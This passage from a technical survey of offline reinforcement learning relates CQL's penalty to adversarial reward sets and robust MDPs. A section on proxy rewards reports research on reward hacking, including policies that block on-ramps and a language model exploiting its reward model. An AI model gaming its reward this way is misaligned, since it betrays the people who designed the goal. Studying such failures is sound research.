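where $J(\pi,\hat M)$ is the expected discounted return in $\hat M$ and $d^{\pi}(s)$ is the discounted frequency with which $\pi$ visits state $s$ there. The argument holds under the same assumptions as the tabular update.

The sum in brackets equals the chi-squared divergence that appeared in the tabular update, because both policies' probabilities sum to one:

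$$\sum_a \frac{(\pi - \beta)^2}{\beta} = \sum_a \frac{\pi^2}{\beta} - 2 + 1 = \sum_a \pi\left(\frac{\pi}{\beta} - 1\right).$$

For a policy that always takes action $a$ in state $s$, the divergence is $1/\beta(a \mid s) - 1$. It equals 0.25 if the behaviour policy takes that action 80 per cent of the time, 4 at 20 per cent and 99 at 1 per cent.

The theorem doesn't extend to every choice of $\mu$. In general, the average deduction under $\pi$ is $\alpha\sum_a \pi(\mu/\beta - 1)$, which can be negative. With $\beta = (0.8, 0.2)$ and $\mu = (0.2, 0.8)$, the penalty raises the value of the policy $\pi = (0.9, 0.1)$ by $0.375\alpha$.

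### An adversary that sets costs

Consider a single state, in which an adversary charges the learner a cost $c(a)$ for taking action $a$. To do so, the adversary must pay the behaviour policy's average of $c^2/4\alpha$. Completing the square gives, for each action,

$$\pi c - \frac{\beta c^2}{4\alpha} = \frac{\alpha \pi^2}{\beta} - \frac{\beta}{4\alpha}\left(c - \frac{2\alpha\pi}{\beta}\right)^2.$$

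The last term vanishes when the adversary charges $c = 2\alpha\pi/\beta$. Its best net gain is therefore $\alpha\sum_a \pi^2/\beta$, which exceeds the CQL penalty by the constant $\alpha$:

$$\alpha\,\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \beta) = \max_c\left\{\sum_a \pi(a)c(a) - \frac{1}{4\alpha}\sum_a \beta(a)c(a)^2\right\} - \alpha.$$

With $\pi = (0.2, 0.8)$ and $\beta = (0.8, 0.2)$, the adversary lowers the reward by $0.5\alpha$ for the action that is common under $\beta$ and by $8\alpha$ for the rare one. This reduces the learner's expected reward by $6.5\alpha$, and the adversary incurs a penalty of $3.25\alpha$, so its net gain is $3.25\alpha$. Subtracting the constant $\alpha$ leaves $2.25\alpha$, which is how much the tabular update lowered the average value for these numbers.

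The term that limits the adversary weights each squared reward reduction by $\beta(a)$, so the adversary can lower the reward of a rare action more than that of a common one. Sampling error in the rewards is also larger for rare actions. If the dataset visits a state $n$ times, it contains about $n\beta(a)$ observations of action $a$, and the squared error in that action's average reward is proportional to $1/(n\beta(a))$. This error shrinks as $n$ grows, but with a constant $\alpha$ the adversary is as strong in a state with a million visits as in one with ten.

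### One set for every policy

In a full decision process, the adversary's total payment is an average over the states that the learned policy visits. A budget written for the whole environment therefore changes with the policy, and the set of affordable costs changes with it. To remove this dependence, one can subtract the payment and the constant from every cost in the same state:

$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) - \frac{1}{4\alpha}\sum_b \beta(b \mid s)\,c(s,b)^2 - \alpha.$$

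Whenever the learner is in that state, it now receives the same amount from the adversary, whichever action it takes. If the adversary can choose any $c$ in each state, the resulting costs $\tilde c$ form a set that depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$ but not on $\pi$. For every policy, the worst-case return over the rewards $r - \tilde c$ equals the CQL objective. The set is rectangular by state, so the equality also holds from every starting state.

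The adversary may change the rewards in a state in any way, provided that the behaviour policy's average reward there rises by at least $1/(4\alpha)$ times the variance of the changes under $\beta$. In the example, the worst case raises the reward of the common action by $3.75\alpha$ and lowers that of the rare action by the same amount. This raises the behaviour policy's average reward by $2.25\alpha$. The variance of the changes is $9\alpha^2$, which divided by $4\alpha$ is also $2.25\alpha$, so the condition holds with equality. The learned policy's average reward falls by $2.25\alpha$.

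This adversary can never make the behaviour policy look worse than it does in the data, so the penalty offers no protection if the recorded behaviour did well by chance.

CQL lowers the rare action's value by $3\alpha$ and raises the common action's by $0.75\alpha$. The worst-case rewards move the two actions in the same directions, but by $3.75\alpha$ each. Both pairs of changes lower the average under $\pi$ by $2.25\alpha$, but the gap between the two actions changes by $7.5\alpha$ under the worst-case rewards and by only $3.75\alpha$ in CQL's Q-function.

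This factor of two can affect training. Theorem 3.5 compares policies after each has been fully evaluated, but an actor-critic learner improves its policy against the current Q-values as if the deductions were fixed. Suppose there is one state, the rewards are 1 and 3, $\beta = (0.8, 0.2)$ and $\alpha = 4$. The theorem's objective is highest when the policy takes the second action 24 per cent of the time. If a learner alternates between evaluation and improvement with no entropy bonus, its only fixed point is at 28 per cent, where the two Q-values are equal. That is the optimum for $\alpha = 2$, half the nominal penalty weight.

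### Other penalties, other sets of rewards

The same duality holds for many penalties on a policy. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, derive the worst-case rewards for a family of divergences that includes half the chi-squared divergence. With the matching penalty weight, their formula gives the changes of $3.75\alpha$ above. For a penalty of $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \beta)$, the adversary's costs must satisfy

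$$\sum_a \beta(a \mid s)\, e^{c(s,a)/\lambda} \le 1$$

in every state, and the worst case is $c = \lambda\log(\pi/\beta)$. In the two-action example, the adversary charges $1.39\lambda$ for the rare action and pays the learner $1.39\lambda$ for the common one.

The chi-squared penalty grows much faster than the KL penalty as actions become rarer under $\beta$. If a policy always takes an action with probability 1 per cent under $\beta$, the worst-case loss is $4.6\lambda$ for the KL penalty and $99\alpha$ for the chi-squared penalty. At 0.1 per cent, the losses are $6.9\lambda$ and $999\alpha$.

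Brekelmans and colleagues prove that the policy's return under any reward function in the set is at least its penalised return under the original one. They illustrate the adversary in a grid world where the agent gets 5 points for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. In the square to the left of the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving right and raises it for moving up or down, towards the water. The form of the divergence alone determines these changes, and the data contain no evidence that the designer got these particular rewards wrong.

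Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, give the most general version. They consider any objective that is a concave function of how often the policy visits each state and action, subject to a continuity condition and with fixed transitions. The highest attainable value of the objective equals

$$\min_{r'}\ \left\{\max_{\pi} J(\pi, r') + \text{price}(r')\right\},$$

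where the convex conjugate of the objective determines the price of the reward function $r'$. The CQL objective qualifies. In terms of visit frequencies $d(s,a)$ with state totals $d(s)$, its penalty is a sum of terms $d(s,a)^2/(d(s)\beta(a \mid s))$, and $x^2/y$ is convex for positive $y$.

Their second theorem states that the learned policy is optimal for the adversary's reward, but under a further condition, which the entropy penalty meets, every policy is optimal for that reward. The reward then has the form $V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ for some function $V$, and its terms cancel along any trajectory, so every policy earns the same return. Brekelmans and colleagues describe the same situation as an indifference condition, which holds for all actions that the optimal policy takes with positive probability. The useful guarantee is therefore the lower bound on return across the set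 of reward functions.

Husain and colleagues also relate the penalised problem to Q-function training by rewriting it as a search for a $Q$ that minimises a penalty on the Bellman error plus the highest Q-value in the starting states. CQL likewise combines a Bellman error with a term that lowers high Q-values, but it lowers them at the states in the dataset and adds a term that raises the values of recorded actions. Equality also requires a non-decreasing conjugate. A squared error lacks this property because it counts errors in both directions, so the result weakens to an inequality.

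Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning is the best-known special case. It adds a multiple $\lambda$ of the policy's entropy to the reward, which keeps the policy random. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, analyse it with the constraint $\sum_a e^{c(s,a)/\lambda} \le 1$, which lacks the reference probabilities. With two actions and no change in reward, the left side is 2, so the original reward lies outside the set. The worst case, $c = \lambda\log\pi$, is never positive, and because $c$ is subtracted from the reward, the adversary only raises rewards. If it changes both actions' rewards equally, it must raise them by at least $0.69\lambda$. This minimum grows with $\lambda$, which makes a stronger penalty look less robust.

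Brekelmans and colleagues trace these odd conclusions to the missing reference distribution. Replacing the entropy with the negative KL divergence from a uniform policy subtracts a constant, $\lambda\log A$ for $A$ actions, from the objective at every step. The optimal policy stays the same, but the set now contains the original reward and grows with $\lambda$. Two objectives with the same optimal policy can therefore correspond to different sets of reward functions.

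A converse result supports the same caution. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that for any collection of reward functions, some maximum-entropy problem has a solution that is optimal for the worst reward in the collection. The proof sets the reward in that problem to $\log\pi^\star(a \mid s)$, where $\pi^\star$ is the robust policy. The same construction works for any policy that gives every action some probability, and it requires knowing the robust policy before writing down the reward.

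### Uncertain transitions need a further term

*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) starts from the set instead of the penalty. It shows that, for known transitions and a reward set that is rectangular by state, the worst-case value of a policy equals its value when a penalty is subtracted from the reward in each state. The penalty is the largest expected reduction in reward that the set allows in that state. If the possible reward changes in a state form a Euclidean ball of radius $\kappa$, the penalty is $\kappa$ times the length of the vector of action probabilities. With two actions, this is $0.71\kappa$ for a uniform policy, $0.82\kappa$ for probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and $\kappa$ for a policy that always takes one action.

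Derman and colleagues also construct reward sets for the KL and entropy penalties, but these sets change with the policy because they limit each action's reward separately. A fixed set with separate limits always produces a penalty that is linear in the action probabilities, which the KL divergence is not. Brekelmans and colleagues constrain the rewards of all actions in a state jointly, so their set does not need to change with the policy.

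Uncertain transitions are different. For any one policy, making bad next states more likely has the same effect as some cut in reward. In the earlier backup with 100 observations, moving probability from a state worth 10 to a state worth 0 had the same effect as cutting the reward by 0.72. If the two states were worth 20 and 0, the same change in probabilities would correspond to a cut of 1.44. The size of the cut depends on the values, so a penalty on the policy alone cannot represent it. Derman and colleagues show that the penalty gains a second term that depends on the value function. When the changes in reward and in transitions each form a Euclidean ball, the penalty becomes

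$$\|\pi(\cdot \mid s)\|\,\left(\kappa + \gamma\,\kappa_P\,\|V\|\right),$$

where $\kappa_P$ is the radius of the ball around the transition probabilities.

The ball doesn't require the changed transition probabilities to sum to one, so the penalty depends on the size of the values and not on how much they differ. If every next state is worth 10, changing the transition probabilities can't alter the expected next value if they sum to one, but the penalty is still positive.

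Using the penalty is faster than searching explicitly for the worst case. On a 5-by-5 grid, Derman and colleagues evaluated a uniform policy in 0.02 seconds with the penalty and 54.8 seconds with the search, and both methods gave the same values. Ordinary evaluation took 0.008 seconds. The contraction proof requires $\kappa_P$ to be at most about $(1-\gamma)/(\gamma\sqrt S)$ for $S$ states, which is 0.002 for 25 states at $\gamma = 0.99$.

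Derman and Mannor (2020) had earlier proved only an inequality. In *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, they estimate one transition model from each recorded episode and put a Wasserstein ball around the resulting collection of models. They prove that a policy's worst-case value is at least its average value across the models, minus the ball's radius times a factor that depends on the policy. They have only an upper bound on this factor, and they suggest subtracting the bound instead. Because the bound is the same for all policies, subtracting it gives a safe estimate of value but leaves the ranking of the policies unchanged.

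In *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation*, Gu, He and colleagues (2025) keep the two protections separate. They take the worst case over transitions and subtract a KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy. They add the KL penalty mainly because it gives the best policy an explicit exponential form, whereas picking the single best action is hard when the action space is large or continuous. Their learner works online and explores optimistically, so their guarantees don't apply to learning from a fixed dataset.

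### Rewards that only approximate the goal

In a simulated benchmark, a program computes the recorded rewards exactly, so the reward adversary is mainly a mathematical device. There is real doubt about the rewards when designers optimise a proxy for what they want. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a good proxy as one that has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulator, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. A program that maximises average speed learns to block the on-ramps, so motorway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramps never move.

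Let $\tilde\Delta$ and $\Delta$ be the improvements over the base policy in average proxy reward and average true reward, each measured in standard deviations under the base policy. Let $\chi^2$ be the divergence between the two policies' visit frequencies. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\Delta \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde\Delta - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

To prove the bound, we standardise both rewards and write the proxy as $r$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a residual, which has mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the residual's average under the new policy is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, which gives the bound. Duchi and Namkoong's calculation uses the same inequality with the roles reversed. Here, the policy fixes the distribution, and the adversary chooses the part of the proxy unrelated to the goal.

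If $r = 0.8$, $\chi^2 = 2.25$ and the proxy improves by 1.2 standard deviations, the true reward improves by at least 0.375. With $r = 0.5$ the bound is negative, and hacking is possible. One can also compute the exact worst case over all true rewards with the given correlation, which is

$$r\tilde\Delta - \sqrt{(1-r^2)(\chi^2 - \tilde\Delta^2)}.$$

It equals 0.42 in the example with $r = 0.8$. When the proxy improves, this expression is positive exactly when the bound is, so the bound is positive in every case where the correlation alone guarantees an improvement.

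The theorem suggests maximising the proxy return minus $\tilde\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\tilde\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy. The correlation $r$ between the proxy and the unobserved reward is unknown in practice, so a user has to guess the penalty weight.

This penalty also differs from CQL's in that it compares how often the two policies reach each state and action, whereas CQL's adds up differences between their action probabilities at the states the learned policy visits. Small differences in action can lead to very different states. Suppose the base policy gives a patient a low insulin dose half the time, and a new policy does so 60 per cent of the time. The chi-squared divergence between the action probabilities is only 0.04 at each step. But if the state records the number of low doses so far, the divergence between the state distributions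 after 100 steps is about 50. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty based on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five settings. The pandemic simulator's proxy left out the political cost of lockdowns, and the glucose simulator's proxy prioritised the cost of insulin over the patient's health. In the tomato-watering grid world, the proxy rewarded a robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants looked watered. For the language model, the proxy was a small reward model and the true reward was a larger one. To penalise differences in visit frequencies, they trained a second network to tell the two policies' visits apart and used its output to adjust the reward. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, at the best penalty weight they tried. Higher is better.

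| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | Actions, KL | Actions, $\chi^2$ | Visits, KL | Visits, $\chi^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
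| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |

Without a penalty, optimising the proxy did serious damage in every setting. In the glucose simulator, switching the penalty from actions to visits mattered far more than the choice of divergence. When the penalty applied to visits to state-action pairs, chi-squared beat KL in all four settings. When it applied to visits to states only, each divergence did better in two settings. For penalties on actions, the kind CQL uses, KL did slightly better in three of the five settings.

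The experiments provide little evidence about CQL itself. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their policies through interaction with the simulators, and they point out that the difficulty in offline learning is missing data, whereas in their setting it is a wrong reward. They leave the use of offline algorithms against reward hacking to future work.

### Preference training of language models

For language models, a penalty on the action probabilities is the same as a penalty on visits. Developers commonly train a reward model on human comparisons between responses, then train the language model to score well on it, with a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model. The two penalties are the same because each prompt gets one response, and that response doesn't influence which prompt comes next.

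*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang et al., 2024) proposes the chi-squared divergence as a better-founded alternative to KL for learning from preference data. In a simplified version of the argument, fix a prompt, let $\beta$ be the reference model, and suppose the estimated reward has root-mean-square error $\varepsilon$ under $\beta$. Define the coverage measure $C_\pi = \sum_a \pi^2/\beta = 1 + \chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \beta)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error in the estimated average reward of any policy $\pi$ is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{C_\pi}$.

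Now let the learner choose the policy $\hat\pi$ that maximises the estimated reward minus $b\,C_\pi$, and compare it with any other policy $\pi^\star$. Writing $\hat C$ and $C^\star$ for their coverage,

$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \le \varepsilon\sqrt{C^\star} + b\,(C^\star - \hat C) + \varepsilon\sqrt{\hat C} \le \varepsilon\sqrt{C^\star} + b\,C^\star + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4b}.$$

The last step uses $\varepsilon\sqrt{\hat C} \le b\,\hat C + \varepsilon^2/4b$, so the coverage of the learned policy cancels. Choosing $b = \varepsilon/(2\sqrt{C^\star})$ gives a loss of at most $2\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\star}$. As with lower confidence bounds, single-policy coverage is enough. Huang and colleagues prove a bound that has the same three terms with larger constants, plus further terms for a second source of error.

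This cancellation doesn't occur with a KL penalty. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the reference model gives a response once in 10,000 times, the estimated reward for that response could be wrong by as much as 10, unless the rewards have a narrower range. A KL penalty with weight $b$ deducts $9.2b$ from a policy that always gives this response, so $b$ must be at least 1.1 to cover the error. For a response with probability one in a million, the possible error is 100, the KL penalty is $13.8b$, and the required weight rises to 7.2. A chi-squared penalty with a weight of 0.01 deducts about 100 in the first case and about 10,000 in the second.

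The stronger penalty also discourages good responses that the reference model rarely gives. If the best response has probability 1 in 10,000, then $\sqrt{C^\star}$ is 100 and the bound on the loss is 20, which is too large to be useful for most reward scales. The learner can still compete with any good response that is common in the data.

Laidlaw and colleagues describe the work of Huang and colleagues as primarily theoretical. Their own language-model experiment is a more practical comparison, although it uses online training. Across five runs, the chi-squared penalty reached a median score of 16.94 (standard deviation 0.07) and the KL penalty reached 16.81 (standard deviation 0.27). The difference of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs. The scores came from a larger reward model, not a person. They didn't train directly on this larger model to get an upper limit,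 because they found that the language model could exploit it too.

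## Scarce data and changed environments as two separate problems

An offline learner sees only a sample of data from its environment, so its estimate of that environment can be wrong. Even with an accurate estimate, its policy can fail when it runs in a different environment. For example, a robot may learn from thousands of hours of walking on dry floors and then have to walk on wet ones. More hours on dry floors would reduce the sampling error but provide no information about how wet floors differ. On this view, conservatism addresses the sampling error and robustness addresses the change in environment, so the two have different purposes despite the similar formulas in the preceding sections.

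### Estimation error and environment change

Take one action in one state. Let $P^0$ be its next-state distribution in the environment that produced the data, $\hat P$ the observed frequencies after $N$ observations, and $P^{\text{new}}$ the distribution where the policy will run. For fixed next-state values $V$, the error in the expected next value has two parts:

$$\sum_{s'} (\hat P - P^{\text{new}})(s')\,V(s') = \underbrace{\sum_{s'} (\hat P - P^0)(s')\,V(s')}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{\sum_{s'} (P^0 - P^{\text{new}})(s')\,V(s')}_{\text{environment change}}.$$

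The estimation error shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ as the dataset size $N$ grows, so a margin that covers it should also shrink to zero. The size of the environment change does not depend on $N$, so an uncertainty set that covers it needs a radius that reflects the expected change and does not shrink with more data from the old environment.

The earlier backup example shows the difference. An action led to a state worth 10 in 80 per cent of the observations and to a state worth 0 in the rest, so the mean next value was 8 and the standard deviation 4. For a chi-squared ball without the factor of one half, the worst case is 8 minus 4 times the square root of the radius. The table compares a radius of $4/N$ with a constant radius of 0.04, assuming that the observed proportions stay the same.

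| Observations $N$ | Radius $4/N$ | Worst case, radius $4/N$ | Worst case, radius 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 5.47 | 7.20 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 7.20 | 7.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 7.75 | 7.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.0004 | 7.92 | 7.20 |

Suppose a second action leads with certainty to a state worth 7.5. After 10,000 observations, a learner with the shrinking radius prefers the first action and a learner with the constant radius prefers the second. If the environment hasn't changed, the first action is worth about 8, so the constant radius leads to the wrong choice, however much data arrives. If the probability of the good state has fallen to 0.72, at the edge of the constant ball, the first action is worth 7.2 and the shrinking radius leads to the wrong choice. At $N = 10$, the constant radius is not cautious enough, because its margin of 0.8 is less than one standard error.

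Chen and colleagues make the same distinction in their chapter on robust learning. The learner collects its data exactly as in the ordinary problem, and only the measure of success changes. Its policy's worst-case value over the set must now be close to the best achievable. With unlimited data, the learner would find the policy with the best worst-case value, which may not be the best policy in the old environment.

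Changing the target can also raise or lower the amount of data the learner needs, depending on the shape of the uncertainty set. Suppose a simulator supplies equally many transitions for every state and action, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and $\gamma = 0.99$. According to the bounds Chen and colleagues present, a total variation set of radius 0.1 reduces the required data to about a tenth of the ordinary amount, whereas a chi-squared set of radius 1 raises it about a hundredfold. The total variation adversary can move a tenth of the probability to the worst state at every step. The worst-case values of any two states therefore differ by at most $1/(1 - 0.9\gamma)$, or about 9, instead of 100, and smaller differences are easier to estimate. A margin for sampling error could not have this effect because it does not change the quantity being estimated.

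### A penalty on top of a robust backup

Some learners face both problems, with little data from an environment that will also change. Shi and Chi (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, handle them with separate terms. Their set is a KL ball of fixed radius $\rho$ around the observed frequencies (they call the radius $\sigma$), and they subtract a data-driven penalty $b$ from the robust backup:

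$$Q(s,a) = \max\left\{r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p\,:\,\mathrm{KL}(p\|\hat P_{s,a}) \le \rho}\ \sum_{s'} p(s')V(s') - b(s,a),\ 0\right\}.$$

Apart from small correction terms and a cap at $1/(1-\gamma)$, the largest possible return, the penalty is

$$b(s,a) = \frac{c_b}{\rho(1-\gamma)}\sqrt{\frac{\log(\cdot)}{\hat p_{\min}(s,a)\,N(s,a)}},$$

where $c_b$ is a constant, the logarithm contains the size of the problem and the tolerated chance of failure, and $\hat p_{\min}(s,a)$ is the smallest positive frequency among the observed next states. An action that never occurs in the data gets the full cap, which brings its value down to 0.

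The margins from ordinary offline learning would not be enough here, because the worst case is a non-linear function of the estimated probabilities and can magnify their errors. Suppose an action leads to a bad state 1 per cent of the time. With a KL radius of 0.145, the adversary can raise this to 10 per cent. If the observed frequency is only 0.5 per cent, the adversary can raise it to about 7.8 per cent, so an error of half a percentage point in the estimate becomes an error of more than two points in the worst case. If the bad state is missing from the data, which happens in 37 per cent of samples of size 100, the adversary cannot use it and the error is ten points. Dividing by $\hat p_{\min}$ widens the margin for actions with rare outcomes. The guarantee also requires enough samples for every possible transition from the covered pairs to appear in the data with high probability.

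Shi and Chi's coverage condition extends single-policy coverage to changed environments. With $\pi^\star$ for the optimal robust policy, $d^{\pi^\star}_P$ for its visit frequencies under transitions $P$, and $\mathcal{U}$ for the KL set around the true old environment, the coefficient is

$$C_{\text{rob}} = \max_{s,a}\ \max_{P \in \mathcal{U}}\ \frac{\min\{d^{\pi^\star}_P(s,a),\,1/S\}}{d^{D}(s,a)}.$$

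The data must therefore cover whatever the robust policy would encounter in any environment in the set. Suppose a problem has ten states, and both the robust policy and the behaviour policy reach one of them 1 per cent of the time in the old environment and take the same action there. The ratio for that state is 1. If the adversary can change the environment so that the robust policy reaches the state 10 per cent of the time, the ratio rises to 10, even though the dataset and the policy are the same.

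Under this condition, and above the minimum sample size, Shi and Chi's method comes within $\epsilon$ of the best worst-case value after on the order of

$$\frac{S\,C_{\text{rob}}}{p^\star_{\min}(1-\gamma)^4\rho^2\epsilon^2}$$

transitions, where $p^\star_{\min}$ is the smallest positive transition probability along the robust policy's path in the old environment. For radii near $\log(1/p^\star_{\min})$, they prove a lower bound with the same dependence on every quantity except the horizon, where the gap is a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$.

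The result is much weaker for small radii. At $\rho = 0$ the problem is ordinary offline learning, for which $SC/((1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2)$ transitions suffice, yet Shi and Chi's expression grows without limit as $\rho$ approaches 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $p^\star_{\min} = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.01$, it is a million times the ordinary requirement if the coverage coefficients are equal. The penalty also contains $1/\rho$, so it is largest for a user who expects almost no change. Shi and Chi mention a later algorithm for simulator data. Its data requirement stops depending on the radius once the radius is small, but grows faster as the smallest transition probability shrinks.

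### Double pessimism

Blanchet, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replace the penalty with another worst case. Their learner fits a transition model by maximum likelihood and forms a confidence region $\hat{\mathcal{P}}$ of models that make similar predictions on the recorded pairs. Each model $P$ in the region has its own set $\Phi(P)$ of perturbed environments. The learner then picks the policy with the highest value of

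$$\hat J(\pi) = \inf_{P \in \hat{\mathcal{P}}}\ \inf_{\tilde P \in \Phi(P)} J(\pi, \tilde P).$$

The outer infimum covers estimation error and is taken over a region that shrinks as data accumulates, while the inner infimum covers environment change and is taken over a set whose size stays fixed.

In the example with the table, let the confidence region be the ball of radius $4/N$ and let each $\Phi(P)$ be a ball of radius 0.04. The doubly pessimistic next value is 4.47 after 10 observations, 6.30 after 100, 6.91 after 1,000 and 7.11 after 10,000, and it approaches 7.2 as $N$ grows. With 100 observations, each ball on its own gives 7.2. This value would be too high if the good state's probability was 0.72 in the old environment, lower than the sample suggested, and then fell to 0.63 in the new one.

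The argument for lower confidence bounds also works with worst-case values in place of ordinary ones. If the confidence region contains the true old environment, the loss is at most the amount by which $\hat J$ underestimates the optimal robust policy's value, so the data need to cover only that policy across the perturbed environments. Blanchet and colleagues call this robust partial coverage and measure it by the squared ratio of the policy's visit frequencies to the data's, averaged over the data distribution, at the worst step and in the worst perturbed environment. In the example where visits to one state rise from 1 to 10 per cent, this average is about 1.8 if we treat all other states as one, while the largest ratio is 10. Blanchet and colleagues also state that their coefficient is at most $C_{\text{rob}}^2$, the square of Shi and Chi's clipped coefficient. This can't hold in general,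 because an average squared ratio is at least 1 and $C_{\text{rob}}$ can be as small as $1/S$.

How much the data must cover depends on the perturbation set. A KL adversary can't send the robust policy to states it would never reach in the original environment. A total variation adversary can send it to any state with some probability, so from the second step onwards the data must include the robust policy's action in every state. Partial coverage then means only that other actions may be missing.

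With $n$ recorded trajectories, the loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. For finitely many states and total variation sets, it is of order $H^2\sqrt{C S^2 A/n}$, where $H$ is the number of steps per trajectory and $C$ is the robust partial coverage coefficient. For KL sets, the bound has an extra factor of $e^{H/\lambda}/\rho$, where $\lambda$ is a constant from a regularity assumption. With $H = 20$ and $\lambda = 2$, the exponential alone is about 22,000, so the bound requires nearly 500 million times as many trajectories for the same loss. Blanchet and colleagues note that Shi and Chi's techniques would remove the exponential for finite problems, but the bound would then depend on the rarest state-action pairs and transitions.

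Double pessimism applies to more problems than Shi and Chi's penalty, which relies on counts for each state-action pair and on the form of the KL set. Blanchet and colleagues also cover models based on kernels and neural networks. However, their confidence region limits errors only on average over the dataset, so finding the worst model has the same computational difficulty as in Uehara and Sun's method, whereas Shi and Chi need only a one-dimensional optimisation for each pair.

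### Linear models

Wang, Shi and Chi (2024), in *Sample Complexity of Offline Distributionally Robust Linear Markov Decision Processes*, return to an explicit penalty for problems with many states. They use linear MDPs with $d$ components and known weights $\phi_i(s,a)$, and the adversary can move each component within a total variation ball of fixed radius. Their penalty is

$$b(s,a) = w\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i(s,a)\sqrt{(\Lambda^{-1})_{ii}}, \qquad \Lambda = I + \sum_{\text{data}} \phi\,\phi^{\top},$$

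where $w$ is a weight of order $H\sqrt d$, up to a logarithm, and the sum runs over the recorded pairs at the same step. If every state-action pair has its own component, $\Lambda$ is diagonal and the penalty is $w/\sqrt{N(s,a)+1}$, a margin based on counts. In general, it adds up the uncertainty about each component, which suits an adversary that moves the components separately.

The coverage condition applies to features instead of individual states, and many states can share a feature. The data must vary enough in every feature that the robust policy would use in some perturbed environment. The method then needs on the order of $C_{\text{rob}}d^2H^4/\epsilon^2$ trajectories, with $C_{\text{rob}}$ redefined for features, compared with $C_1d^4H^4/\epsilon^2$ for Blanchet and colleagues' method. Since $C_{\text{rob}} \le d\,C_1$, the first bound is smaller by at least a factor of $d$. It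 contains no $1/\rho$, so combining the two protections does not by itself cause the large penalties that Shi and Chi's method applies at small radii.

However, this result also requires a number of trajectories proportional to $1/d^{\text{b}}_{\min}$, where $d^{\text{b}}_{\min}$ is the frequency of the rarest state-action pair that the behaviour policy visits. If that policy can visit a million pairs at some step, the frequency is at most one in a million. The amount of data required therefore still depends partly on the number of states, a dependence the linear model was meant to remove. Wang, Shi and Chi also give a variant that weights observations by their estimated variance and has a tighter bound, but its guarantee holds only if the data cover all features well.

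Gu and colleagues mention an offline method for linear models by Tang and colleagues (2025) that penalises the adversary for each change instead of confining it to a radius. Like the radius, the size of the penalty has to reflect the expected change, not the amount of data.

### One formula, two meanings of the radius

Kumar and colleagues contrast CQL with robust MDPs, which they call highly conservative. This contrast only partly supports dividing methods by whether they address scarce data or a changed environment, because it concerns how much robust methods lower the values. CQL also fits that division imperfectly, since its penalty with a fixed $\alpha$ neither shrinks as data accumulates nor reflects an expected change in the environment.

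Supporters of a single framework can reply that the same min-max formula covers both problems and only the meaning of the radius differs. Several methods for scarce data already use uncertainty sets. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) treats offline learning as robust optimisation over possible transition models, without a separate penalty on unfamiliar actions. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds uncertainty sets from an ensemble of estimates and recovers SAC-N, an existing offline method, when the set is a box. Chen and colleagues list finding the worst-case model consistent with the data as another way to implement pessimism.

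Double pessimism supports the reply too, because two nested infima are equal to one infimum over a larger set:

$$\inf_{P \in \hat{\mathcal{P}}}\ \inf_{\tilde P \in \Phi(P)} J(\pi,\tilde P) = \inf_{\tilde P\,\in\,\bigcup_{P \in \hat{\mathcal{P}}}\Phi(P)} J(\pi,\tilde P).$$

Under total variation, the larger set is a single ball. If the confidence region for each pair is a ball of radius $r_N$, and the perturbations form a ball of radius $\rho$ around each distribution in that region, the union of the perturbation balls has radius $r_N + \rho$, so a planning algorithm needs only the sum of the two radii.

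Whoever sets the radius still needs to know both parts. Sampling theory gives $r_N$, but $\rho$ has to come from knowledge of the new environment. Choosing the total by testing policies on held-out data from the old environment would push $\rho$ towards zero, since those data contain no change to protect against.

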